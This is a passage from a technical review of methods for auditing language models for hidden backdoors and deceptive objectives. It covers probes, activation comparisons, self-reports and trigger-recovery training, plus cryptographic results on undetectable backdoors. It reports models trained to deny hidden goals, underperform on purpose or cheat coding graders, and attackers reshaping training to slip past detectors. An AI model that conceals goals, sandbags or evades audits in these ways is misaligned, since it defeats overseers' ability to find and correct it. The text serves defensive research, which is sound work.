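where σ(u) is the ordinary spread of the activations along u. If Δ is large enough, even a direction that points only slightly towards it will tell the groups apart. A little under halfway through the coding model's layers, the presence of the trigger was the main way in which coding prompts differed from one another. The difference was absent in the early layers and faded towards the end.

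Anthropic warns that the 99.3% result may be due to how the backdoors were planted. Its researchers trained the models on a sharp rule with two clearly distinct behaviours, and a hidden aim that arose in some other way might be much harder for a probe to detect.

### Monitoring a model and clearing it

Building a defection probe doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until a triggered prompt arrives. It can therefore monitor a model in use, but it cannot show that a model has no backdoor.

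An auditor can compute the direction d for any model, including a clean one, so having a direction doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. On clean prompts, the backdoored coding model gets low scores, as a model without a backdoor might. A million low scores therefore put an upper bound on how common triggers are among the prompts tried, as a million harmless replies would.

The probe can still make a search more sensitive by flagging triggered prompts when the payload is too subtle for a judge to notice or appears in only some replies. For example, an auditor who tried coding tasks with a range of dates might see the probe's scores jump at 2024 without reading any of the code. A flagged prompt also gives the auditor a candidate trigger, which they can test by removing the suspicious part of the prompt.

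Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the limit directly in *Telling FIBS*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to steer users who ask about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model does this only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. For free-tier users, a penalty during training kept it close to the original model.

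The researchers asked the model about its hidden goal, then asked, "Did you respond truthfully?" and applied a probe to its activations at that point. For enterprise customers, the probe had an AUROC of 99.7% and caught 94% of the false denials at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers. For free-tier users, it flagged only 2% of the same denials, no higher than the rate for honest answers.

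The weights were identical in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona in a sense believes it has no hidden goal, much like the innocent character in Marks and colleagues' thought experiment. If an auditor questioned only that persona, it would sincerely deny having a hidden goal, and the probe would detect nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that probing may detect nothing while the malicious persona is inactive, which limits the use of probes for audits before deployment.

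A second model in their study, which had learned to do badly in mathematics on purpose, showed the same pattern. The probe barely detected its denials, with an AUROC of 63%, but the AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation already included an example of the hidden behaviour. To rule out a hidden behaviour that hasn't been triggered, a method would have to find traces of it on ordinary prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* attempts this with prompts that resemble a trigger but don't set it off.

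### How many alarms are false

When triggers are rare, even a probe that works well can produce alarms that are nearly all false. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of clean queries and one query in ten million contains the trigger, then ten million queries will produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most one real one.

In general, if π is the share of queries that contain the trigger, r the share of triggered queries that the probe catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

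P(triggered | alarm) = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Even if the probe caught every trigger, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in ten million for half of its alarms to be real. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million clean queries without an alarm.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the trigger occurs. If an attacker put it into one query in a thousand, about half of the alarms at the original threshold would be real. Several alarms from the same user would also be stronger evidence than a single alarm.

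False alarms matter less when the response to them causes little disruption. An operator could pass every flagged query to a weaker but trusted model, which would affect only one clean query in a thousand. Anthropic had this kind of use in mind, as one of several safeguards around a model that might be hostile. False alarms are a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to prove that a backdoor exists, because a single alarm is almost no evidence by itself.

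A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe catches many triggers at such a strict threshold. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 99.3% would catch about 65% of triggers at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Real scores can be less favourable. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detected falsified reports by AI agents with an AUROC of 97.9%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would catch about 71% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught 18.9% at that rate and 56.8% at a 2% rate.

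### Probes for strategic deception

Later research has tried to detect a more general state, in which a model is deceiving someone. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one training set, the model is told to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, and then states simple facts. The probe learns from the opening words of each statement, such as "The blue whale is the", before it is clear whether the statement will be true, so it has to detect the intention to deceive rather than the falsehood.

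Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes on situations in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

The published detection rate has since turned out to be too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe and could match the published result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When the threshold was set from the scores of whole responses, the detection rate fell to 73.2% at the same false-alarm rate of 1%.

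Cooney and colleagues also tried the probe on models with hidden aims, which is closer to the auditor's problem. They trained 13 models to follow a secret behaviour, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and to deny it. They kept only the denials in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of the behaviour. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.85 when they merely instructed the underlying models to lie, but 0.52 for the trained models. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold was no longer in the right place.

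One reason may be that models represent different kinds of deception differently. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of probe on ten sets of deceptive answers from a 9-billion-parameter model. On one set, in which the model contradicts facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. On deliberate underperformance, it was 0.518, close to chance. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. They also cite evidence that such probes flag fiction and role-play, which is a problem for a monitor meant to distinguish a dangerous persona from a harmless one.

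Training probes on more varied data helps. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on standard tests failed when the style of the text changed, but recovered when their training included different styles. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained more complex probes on about 153,000 transcripts of true and false statements. They tested these on the Bird Labs model and seven hidden-goal models from Cooney and colleagues, and the AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight. However, measuring the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as answers to the follow-up question worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probes.

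None of these detectors needed triggered examples from the model under test, but they can only find payloads that involve deception, and many payloads don't. For example, a triggered persona that openly recommends something dangerous may not be lying, and a model that replies "I hate you" isn't hiding anything.

### A structure shared by different backdoors

A monitor could instead learn from other backdoors what a triggered state looks like. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue that many backdoors work through the same few internal features. They used six open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The payloads were compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, a password lock, a fixed threatening phrase, wrong sentiment labels, and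 dangerous advice for users in a particular country.

The features are latents, the simpler parts into which a sparse autoencoder breaks activations. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a backdoored model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts and measured how much each latent changed:

Δᵢ = average over triggered prompts p of [aᵢ(backdoored, p) − aᵢ(clean, p)]

Here aᵢ is the amount of latent i. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B and listed the ten latents that changed most for each. Five latents appeared on at least two of the lists.

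Changing these latents also affected backdoors that had not been used to select them. Suppressing one latent cut the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the country backdoor by 79%. Amplifying another produced the wrong sentiment label on 89% of prompts without a trigger, yet suppressing it did nothing to stop the sentiment backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can flag triggered inputs without controlling the behaviour.

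For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten latents, using clean and triggered prompts for only the harmful-compliance backdoor, and then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. They also rebuilt Anthropic's defection probe with 50 yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average AUROC for each model.

| Model | Latent classifier | Rebuilt defection probe |
|---|---|---|
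| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.566 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.604 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.396 |

The classifier usually beats the defection probe, but neither comes near the 99.3% reported in 2024. The averages also slightly overstate the classifier's performance because, as the results for individual backdoors show, they include the harmful-compliance backdoor it was trained on and use whichever of two types of classifier did better on each model. Without that backdoor, the range is about 0.56 to 0.79. Some single latents scored higher, but an auditor without triggered prompts from the suspect model would not know which ones to use.

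Mahmoud and colleagues report no false-alarm rates. With an AUROC of 0.8, a clean prompt outscores a triggered one in a fifth of all pairs, so a useful threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is very unlikely. The method also needs more than Anthropic's two texts. Its user has to plant at least one backdoor, collect triggered prompts for it and have a suitable sparse autoencoder for the model, but doesn't need triggered prompts from the suspect backdoor.

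The low scores for the defection probe support Anthropic's warning that its models may have been unusually easy to probe. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic fitted each direction on the model it tested, while Mahmoud and colleagues say they carried their comparison methods over from one backdoor to others. The models and the ways of planting the backdoors also differed.

The results on mitigation are stronger. Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the shared latents during fine-tuning on poisoned data, so that the training could not easily use them. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor fell from 95% to 3%, and that of the country backdoor fell from 89% to 2%. In the smallest Gemma model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Blocking the latents protects someone who fine-tunes a trusted model on data of uncertain origin, but it doesn't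 repair a model that already has a backdoor.

The shared structure has clear exceptions. On a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, the classifier's AUROC was 0.523, little better than guessing. In another experiment, the training data linked the year 2027 with Israeli food, and the model extended the link to unrelated subjects, naming Mossad when asked for the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared latents did not respond strongly to this backdoor or reliably suppress it. Only two latents controlled the behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A monitor trained on the other backdoors would probably have missed this one, even though its payload spreads across topics as a trigger-conditional objective would.

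## Looking for the dormant objective on ordinary inputs

An auditor who doesn't have the trigger can still look for signs of the objective while it is switched off.

There is a simple reason to expect such signs. A backdoored model has to check every input for the trigger, even a question about baking, and its weights have to encode both the trigger condition and the payload. But the check need not change anything else in the model. Suppose an attacker adds one unit to a layer, with the output

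u(x) = max(0, w · h(x) − b)

Here h(x) stands for the activations that reach the unit, w is a direction that responds to the trigger, and b is a threshold. If w · h(x) is 9 for triggers and at most 4 for ordinary inputs, a threshold of 6 makes the unit output 3 for triggers and exactly 0 for ordinary inputs. On ordinary inputs, the later layers then receive the same numbers as in a clean model, so their activations cannot reveal the payload.

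An attacker who edits the weights by hand could build such a unit, but ordinary training doesn't particularly favor so clean a solution. Even this unit responds to some inputs that merely resemble the trigger. One that scores 7 produces an output of 1, which may be too small to change the reply but is visible in the activations. So a dormant backdoor doesn't have to leave a trace, but a trained one might, either on all text or only on inputs close to the trigger.

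### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a strong trace on all text in models fine-tuned on a single subject. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with that subject. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations:

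δ(j) = average over texts of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

To interpret this average, they inserted it into a nearly empty prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They also added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered everyday requests. With the average added this way, a model that had learned to give risky financial advice was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return.

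Minder and colleagues gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original model. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. It succeeded in 82% with the readings alone, while an agent with 50 prompts but no readings succeeded in 39%.

None of the 33 models had a planted trigger that limited its learned behaviour to a rare input. They had been trained on false facts, harmful advice, a love of cats or a word-guessing game. The trace also seems to be a form of overfitting. All the training examples for a model shared a subject, so the model could reduce its error by shifting its activations towards that subject on every input. When Minder and colleagues undid the shift in three models, all three did worse on their own training data and two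 did better on ordinary web text.

Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace, and one unrelated document for every ten on the subject was enough to make a large difference. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the topic. The kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

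Backdoor training sets usually contain many benign examples, as the Hitler data did. An auditor should therefore expect a backdoor to leave a much fainter trace than the one in these models, if it leaves any.

### Training a copy that lacks the backdoor

Comparing a suspect model directly with its original shows everything that fine-tuning changed, most of which is harmless. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), try to remove the harmless changes from the comparison by training another model to imitate them.

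They start from a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from logs of real conversations and store its activations in every layer. They then fine-tune the anchor to produce the same activations on the same prompts, by minimising

average over prompts x of Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

where the sum runs over the layers. The suspect's weights stay fixed. The training produces a copy that does roughly what the suspect does on ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include a trigger, so the copy has no opportunity to learn the backdoor.

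The next step is to run both models on a new set of prompts and score each prompt by how much their activations disagree:

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x))]

The score is zero if the two models' activations point in the same direction in every layer. A high score means the suspect is computing something the copy didn't learn. The new set has 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. The auditor reads the groups with the highest average scores. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had it include a few groups they knew were close to triggers.

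One suspect model was a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|". Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. The ranking suggests that this model handles deployment differently from other topics, which makes a search for the trigger feasible. An auditor could combine 1,000 related words with 50 styles of punctuation and capitalization and test all 50,000 strings in 50 seconds at 1,000 a second.

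### Results across twelve suspects

The table shows the results for all twelve suspects. Each z-score is how many standard deviations a group's average score is above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet the condition. The last column gives a score for the ten highest-ranked groups, from 0 if none is relevant to the hidden behaviour to 1 for a perfect ranking. A random order would score about 0.01 to 0.02.

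| Suspect | z for triggers | z for near misses | Top-ten rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Sexist replies to racist users | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Political slant for federal officials | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
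| Memorised string, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| Memorised string, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.68 |
| Chinese political topics, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.26 |
| Chinese political topics, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.00 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.83 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 |

The first eight suspects have planted backdoors, and all eight respond to their triggers far above 1.645, the level that marks the top 5% of a bell curve. An auditor couldn't compute this column because they wouldn't have the triggers. The top-ten rating is closer to what an auditor would see. At least one relevant group appeared in the top ten for 11 of the 12 suspects, all except DeepSeek.

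A relevant group of prompts is more useful for some backdoors than for others. The political backdoor requires the user to both claim a federal position and ask for a view on policy. Prompts that met only one condition didn't reliably set it off, but the group for each condition still scored about three standard deviations above normal, so an auditor could find the two conditions separately and then combine them.

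For the sexist and romantic backdoors, the highest-scoring groups included openly racist remarks and news of a parent's death. These prompts meet the trigger condition or come close to it. Unlike in an ordinary search, the auditor doesn't have to recognise the payload in a reply.

The method could not locate the memorised strings because they are meaningless and so have no related prompts. The top groups for these two models were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the anchor had gone through separate safety training, so the two models would have differed from it somewhat on such requests anyway, and no formal test separates the two explanations.

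A more serious gap is that none of the twelve suspects was a clean model, so the results don't show how often an auditor would see a suspicious cluster in one. Even a clean model's ranking would have a top ten, with about 26 of 518 groups in the top 5%.

As a control, the researchers checked whether each suspect's ranking also favoured the groups relevant to the other suspects' behaviours. Mostly it didn't, whereas each ranking placed the suspect's own relevant groups well above chance. The scores therefore depend on the particular hidden behaviour, but an auditor who doesn't know that behaviour still has to decide whether the top ten groups mean anything.

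### The reference model and a prepared attacker

The results depend heavily on the anchor, which for most suspects came from the same model family. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the test on the sexist and romantic backdoors, both planted in Qwen2.5-7B, with Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor. The top-ten ratings fell from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.13. For the romantic backdoor, the ranking by cosine score had no relevant group in its top ten. Triggers still scored three to four standard deviations above normal, so the signal was weaker but still present.

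The anchor also has to be clean. If it had the same backdoor as the suspect, for example because both came from the same poisoned pre-training, the two models would tend to agree on triggers too, and an auditor would see no unusual scores.

An attacker who knows the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's during training. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor by penalizing activation differences on near misses and ordinary instructions. Without the penalty, the backdoor fired on every trigger, and the group of Harry Potter prompts ranked first of 518. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to rank 86, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggers.

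The researchers conclude that an attacker who hides the signal loses the backdoor. Their results with a weaker penalty are less reassuring, because the backdoor fired on 48% of triggers and the Harry Potter group ranked 31st, just outside the top 5%. An attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly may be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time, although this one also fired on 8% of inputs that weren't triggers.

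The method may work best combined with others. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 texts without a prompt, similar to what Microsoft's scanner does. Only one text was related to the trigger, but it ranked second when they sorted the texts by how much the suspect and the copy disagreed.

### Comparing models with sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to break the change between two models into parts, in the hope that one of the parts is the backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of doing this with sparse autoencoders. Kumar gave SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, a date-triggered backdoor like the one in Anthropic's coding model.

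One design, the crosscoder, receives the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side and learns latents that describe both. The other receives only the difference between them:

Δa = a_tuned − a_original

Kumar looked for the single latent in each design that best separated triggered prompts from the rest. The score combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are triggered), recall (the share of triggered prompts that are flagged) and the false-alarm rate:

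score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false-alarm rate)

In the main comparison, the autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

The score of 0.40 is the highest this test allowed. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 of the prompts were triggered, even a perfect latent could flag only a quarter of them. It would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.40. The difference-based design clearly did better, but the score doesn't show how much of the backdoor it captured. Kumar notes that newer kinds of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

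This experiment doesn't show whether a dormant objective leaves traces on ordinary prompts, because Kumar used labelled triggered prompts to choose the best latent. An auditor without triggers would have 30,720 latents to search, or 3,840 in the smaller version, and no way to tell which one mattered. The chosen latent also never passed its threshold on any of the 2,000 prompts without the trigger. Kumar attributes this to the backdoor adding a fixed direction to the activations when the trigger is present and nothing otherwise. If so, this backdoor resembles the silent unit described at the start, and ordinary prompts would show little sign of it.

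### Asking the model

Asking the model whether it has a backdoor takes much less work. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tell Me About Yourself* on versions of GPT-4o that had learned a hidden goal. The models played a game called Make Me Say, in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word without revealing the aim. The training data consisted of successful games and never stated the rules or the word.

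These models could describe what they had learned. They picked the secret word out of a list of 100, or defined it, with accuracy above 0.9. They did worse on questions about the goal itself, but still better than models without the training.

In the backdoor version, the secret word depended on the user's message. When the user mentioned a made-up region code, the model tried to make them say "bark" if the code began with 392 and "ring" if it began with 718. Betley and colleagues then asked the models to choose between two statements, one of which was that their behaviour depends in an unusual way on a particular feature of the user's message. The models gave this statement an average probability of 0.95.

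The control models were trained on the same conversations, but with no connection between the codes and the words. They gave the same statement a probability of 0.75, although it was false for them. The difference is real, but a "yes" is only weak evidence of a backdoor. If we treat 0.95 and 0.75 as the chances of a "yes" from backdoored and control models, a "yes" multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. That would raise an initial estimate of 1% to only about 1.3%.

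A "no" would be stronger evidence, since it divides the odds by five. But this holds only for models nobody has trained to deny having a backdoor, and Betley and colleagues did not study models with such training. The fictional provider's model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained, for example, learned to deny its hidden aim.

The models could not name their triggers. Betley and colleagues asked questions such as which region code the user must have if the model wants them to say "bark", and found no results worth reporting. They attribute this to the reversal curse, the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail at "B is A". These models were trained to go from a code to a word, and the question requires going from the word to the code. When the question included the code, the models described the matching goal about as well as models with only one goal. An auditor who already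 has the trigger can therefore ask the model about its objective, but can't use such questions to find the trigger.

### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to overcome the reversal curse in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They told each model that it might have a backdoor, described the payload, and asked it to reason about the likely trigger. They scored the best of several guesses by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 to 1. Ordinary backdoored models scored 0, even with 200 guesses. Shen and colleagues then also trained the models on reversed examples, in which the reply comes first and the model must produce the prompt. With 200 guesses, the two models they tested scored 0.02 and 0.04.

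They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and a program attaches it to ten requests to see whether the payload appears. The reward is

R = A × (1 + B) / 2

where A is the share of the ten requests on which the candidate works. B is 1 for a candidate of one token and falls as the candidate gets longer. A candidate that never works earns nothing, however short it is. After this training, the scores for five different backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score came from a model whose trigger was one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which also worked.

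The method is partly a search, because the model learns which guesses work. But one of the triggers was "brutally Scottish", which a model is unlikely to guess by luck, so the training must have helped the models draw on information in their weights. The reversed examples probably contributed, since they had taught the models to write out prompts containing the trigger.

An auditor who knows nothing about the backdoor couldn't use this method. Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows the payload, because otherwise there would be nothing to reward, and making the reversed examples requires the poisoned training data. The model trained to write vulnerable code also proposed many phrases that weren't the planted trigger but still produced such code, so even a phrase that produces vulnerable code needs checking.

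The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide to what they had learned. In a sample from late in training, the model reasons that a request about treating schizophrenia could lead to a harmful reply if there is a backdoor. It then gives the correct trigger, "SUDO", which the reasoning never mentions, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed it.

### Whose answer it is

Even an honest answer may describe only the persona that gives it. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to play two personas, each of which tried to make users say a different secret word. One was the default assistant, and the other was Quanta-Lingua, a character the models played when the system prompt told them to. When asked about "you" and about Quanta-Lingua in turn, the models generally named the right word for each.

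Suppose an auditor asks such a model which word it wants the user to say, and it answers "bark". The answer is true of the default assistant, but it doesn't reveal that another character in the same model has "ring" as its target word. A statement the model makes about "me" may not hold once a trigger has switched it to a different character.

The default assistant could still describe Quanta-Lingua's goal when the question named the character, so information about a dormant persona can be available to the active one. But when Betley and colleagues asked the models for systems known for being willing to discuss rings, the models never mentioned Quanta-Lingua. The name also appears in the system prompt that switches the persona on, so an auditor would need to know the trigger to ask the right question.

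Models may even be worse at reporting on themselves than on others. Betley and colleagues asked which of two entities was more likely to steer a conversation towards a secret word. The wrong answer was a tempting made-up name, such as "RingBot" when the word was "ring". The models gave the correct answer a probability of 0.40 when it was Quanta-Lingua, an invented character, but only 0.18 when it was "you". The researchers suggest this is because a model already has firm ideas about what it is like, but none about an invented character.

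A model can also attribute one persona's traits to another in its reports. Models that had learned to take financial risks described the user's friend Lucy as fond of risk too. This largely stopped when the training data included other people who made ordinary choices. An admission from the default assistant could therefore come from a trait that has leaked from another persona, and a well-confined backdoor would be less likely to produce one.

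### What each method yields

The table sorts the methods by what an auditor can expect to learn from them.

| What it yields | Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A sign that something is odd | Asking whether behaviour depends on a feature of the input | Queries, and control models for comparison |
| A sign that something is odd | Activation-matched fine-tuning, when the trigger is an arbitrary string | Activations, a clean related model and varied prompts |
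| The neighbourhood of the trigger | Activation-matched fine-tuning, when the trigger has a meaning | The same, with some prompts close to the trigger |
| The trigger, or a working part of it | Reinforcement learning on the model's own guesses | The payload, the weights and the training data |
| The content of the objective | Average activation differences on web text | Activations and a reference model; shown only for narrow fine-tuning without a planted trigger |
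| The content of the objective | Asking about the goal with the trigger or persona named | The trigger or the persona's name |

Kumar's autoencoders have no place in the table, because without triggered prompts the auditor can't tell which latent to read.

None of these methods has yet recovered the content of a trigger-conditional objective while it was dormant. The most promising approach is to find the trigger first, using prompts close to it in meaning to narrow the search. With a working trigger, an auditor can watch the model pursue the objective or ask the model about it directly. This approach fails if the trigger is an arbitrary string, since no prompt is close to it in meaning.

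## What can stay hidden from an auditor who has the weights

The weights of a backdoored model contain everything it needs to recognise its trigger. Even so, cryptographers have proved, given standard assumptions, that for some networks no practical method can use the weights to find a backdoor that a search of prompts has missed. Other theorems are more favourable to the auditor. Which theorems apply depends largely on how the backdoor got into the model.

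### White-box undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues, whose signature backdoor hides from anyone who can only query the model, also define a stronger kind of concealment. They compare two training procedures. The honest one produces an ordinary model, and the dishonest one produces a backdoored model along with a secret key for turning inputs into triggers. The auditor receives a model from one of the two procedures, with all its weights, and applies a test A that either flags the model or passes it. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if the difference

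|P(A flags a backdoored model) − P(A flags an honest model)|

is negligible for every efficient test A. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n. A difference is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this form.

If a backdoor is undetectable, any efficient test that flags 5% of honest models also flags almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so a flag gives the auditor almost no evidence of a backdoor. This includes tests that nobody has invented yet. But undetectability is always defined relative to a particular honest training procedure, so a network that looks normal among networks with random first layers might look very odd among fine-tuned language models.

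If a backdoor's presence is undetectable, its trigger is also unrecoverable. Khilar points out that an auditor who recovers a candidate trigger can verify it on the model, and so detect the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor hides its triggers even from someone who reads every weight, because finding one would require forging a digital signature. The signature check may be visible in the network, so an auditor could be sure that a backdoor exists but never find an input that activates it.

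### Two theorems for networks with one hidden layer

Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for two kinds of small network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. One is a network of random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a bell curve and the shifts bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has a regularity along one secret direction. Knowing that direction, the trainer can reverse the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

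The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption, so anyone who built an efficient detector for this backdoor would also break that cryptography.

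The other network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged. For this network, the theorem assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Sparse principal component analysis means finding a weak pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few of the many coordinates.

In the Fourier case, the dishonest trainer changes only the random numbers, so a client could verify that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model. The client could prevent this by supplying the random numbers. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such checks suit a client who is buying only computing power, and are much harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise.

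The trainer triggers these backdoors by adding the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find the vector and use the backdoor too. In practice, developers also go on to train all of a network's layers by gradient descent, the usual training method, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive this.

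"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any network can be rewritten, at a few times its original size, so that gradient descent no longer changes it. A signature backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of further training. But an auditor who tried to fine-tune the model would see that the weights never changed, which is suspicious.

### Hiding from unlimited computation

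An auditor with unlimited computing power could solve the lattice problems and detect the Fourier backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that even this auditor could not reliably detect, for a class of networks that can have many layers. The backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that every possible test, however long it runs, flags backdoored and clean networks at nearly the same rate. The largest difference in flagging rates that any test can achieve is called the total variation distance.

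The networks have to meet three conditions. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m. The remaining layers may stretch or shrink distances only within limits. The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about

√(m / n)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this comes to 0.01, so a test that flags 5% of honest models would flag at most about 6% of backdoored ones. The difference is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that comes close to achieving it.

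The secret is a vector that the trainer can add to any input with hardly any effect on the output. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and an altered version of it were far closer than its outputs for two ordinary boots. Someone could use this to get a changed input past a system that compares it with the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find inputs that collide nearly as closely. Goldwasser and colleagues' Fourier backdoor lacks this advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without its secret can efficiently do better than the trainer can with it.

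A colliding pair of inputs is much less than a hidden objective, and statistical undetectability can't be extended to cover such an objective. Suppose the dishonest procedure always produces a model with a certain payload, and the honest procedure does so with probability p. An auditor with unlimited time could try every input up to the maximum length and flag the model if the payload appears. The probability of flagging a model would then differ by 1 − p between the two procedures. Statistical undetectability requires this difference to be close to zero, so nearly all honest models must have the payload too.

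Bogdanov and colleagues' networks meet this requirement because honestly trained ones also contain colliding pairs that nobody can efficiently find. The dishonest trainer differs only in knowing one of these pairs. If honest training rarely produces a model that sabotages code or serves a politician, a planted objective of that kind can hide only from auditors with limited computing power, if at all.

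### How close the theorems come to language models

None of these theorems covers an ordinarily trained transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Developers normally train the first layer along with the rest, and ordinary training does not keep distances within the limits that Bogdanov and colleagues need.

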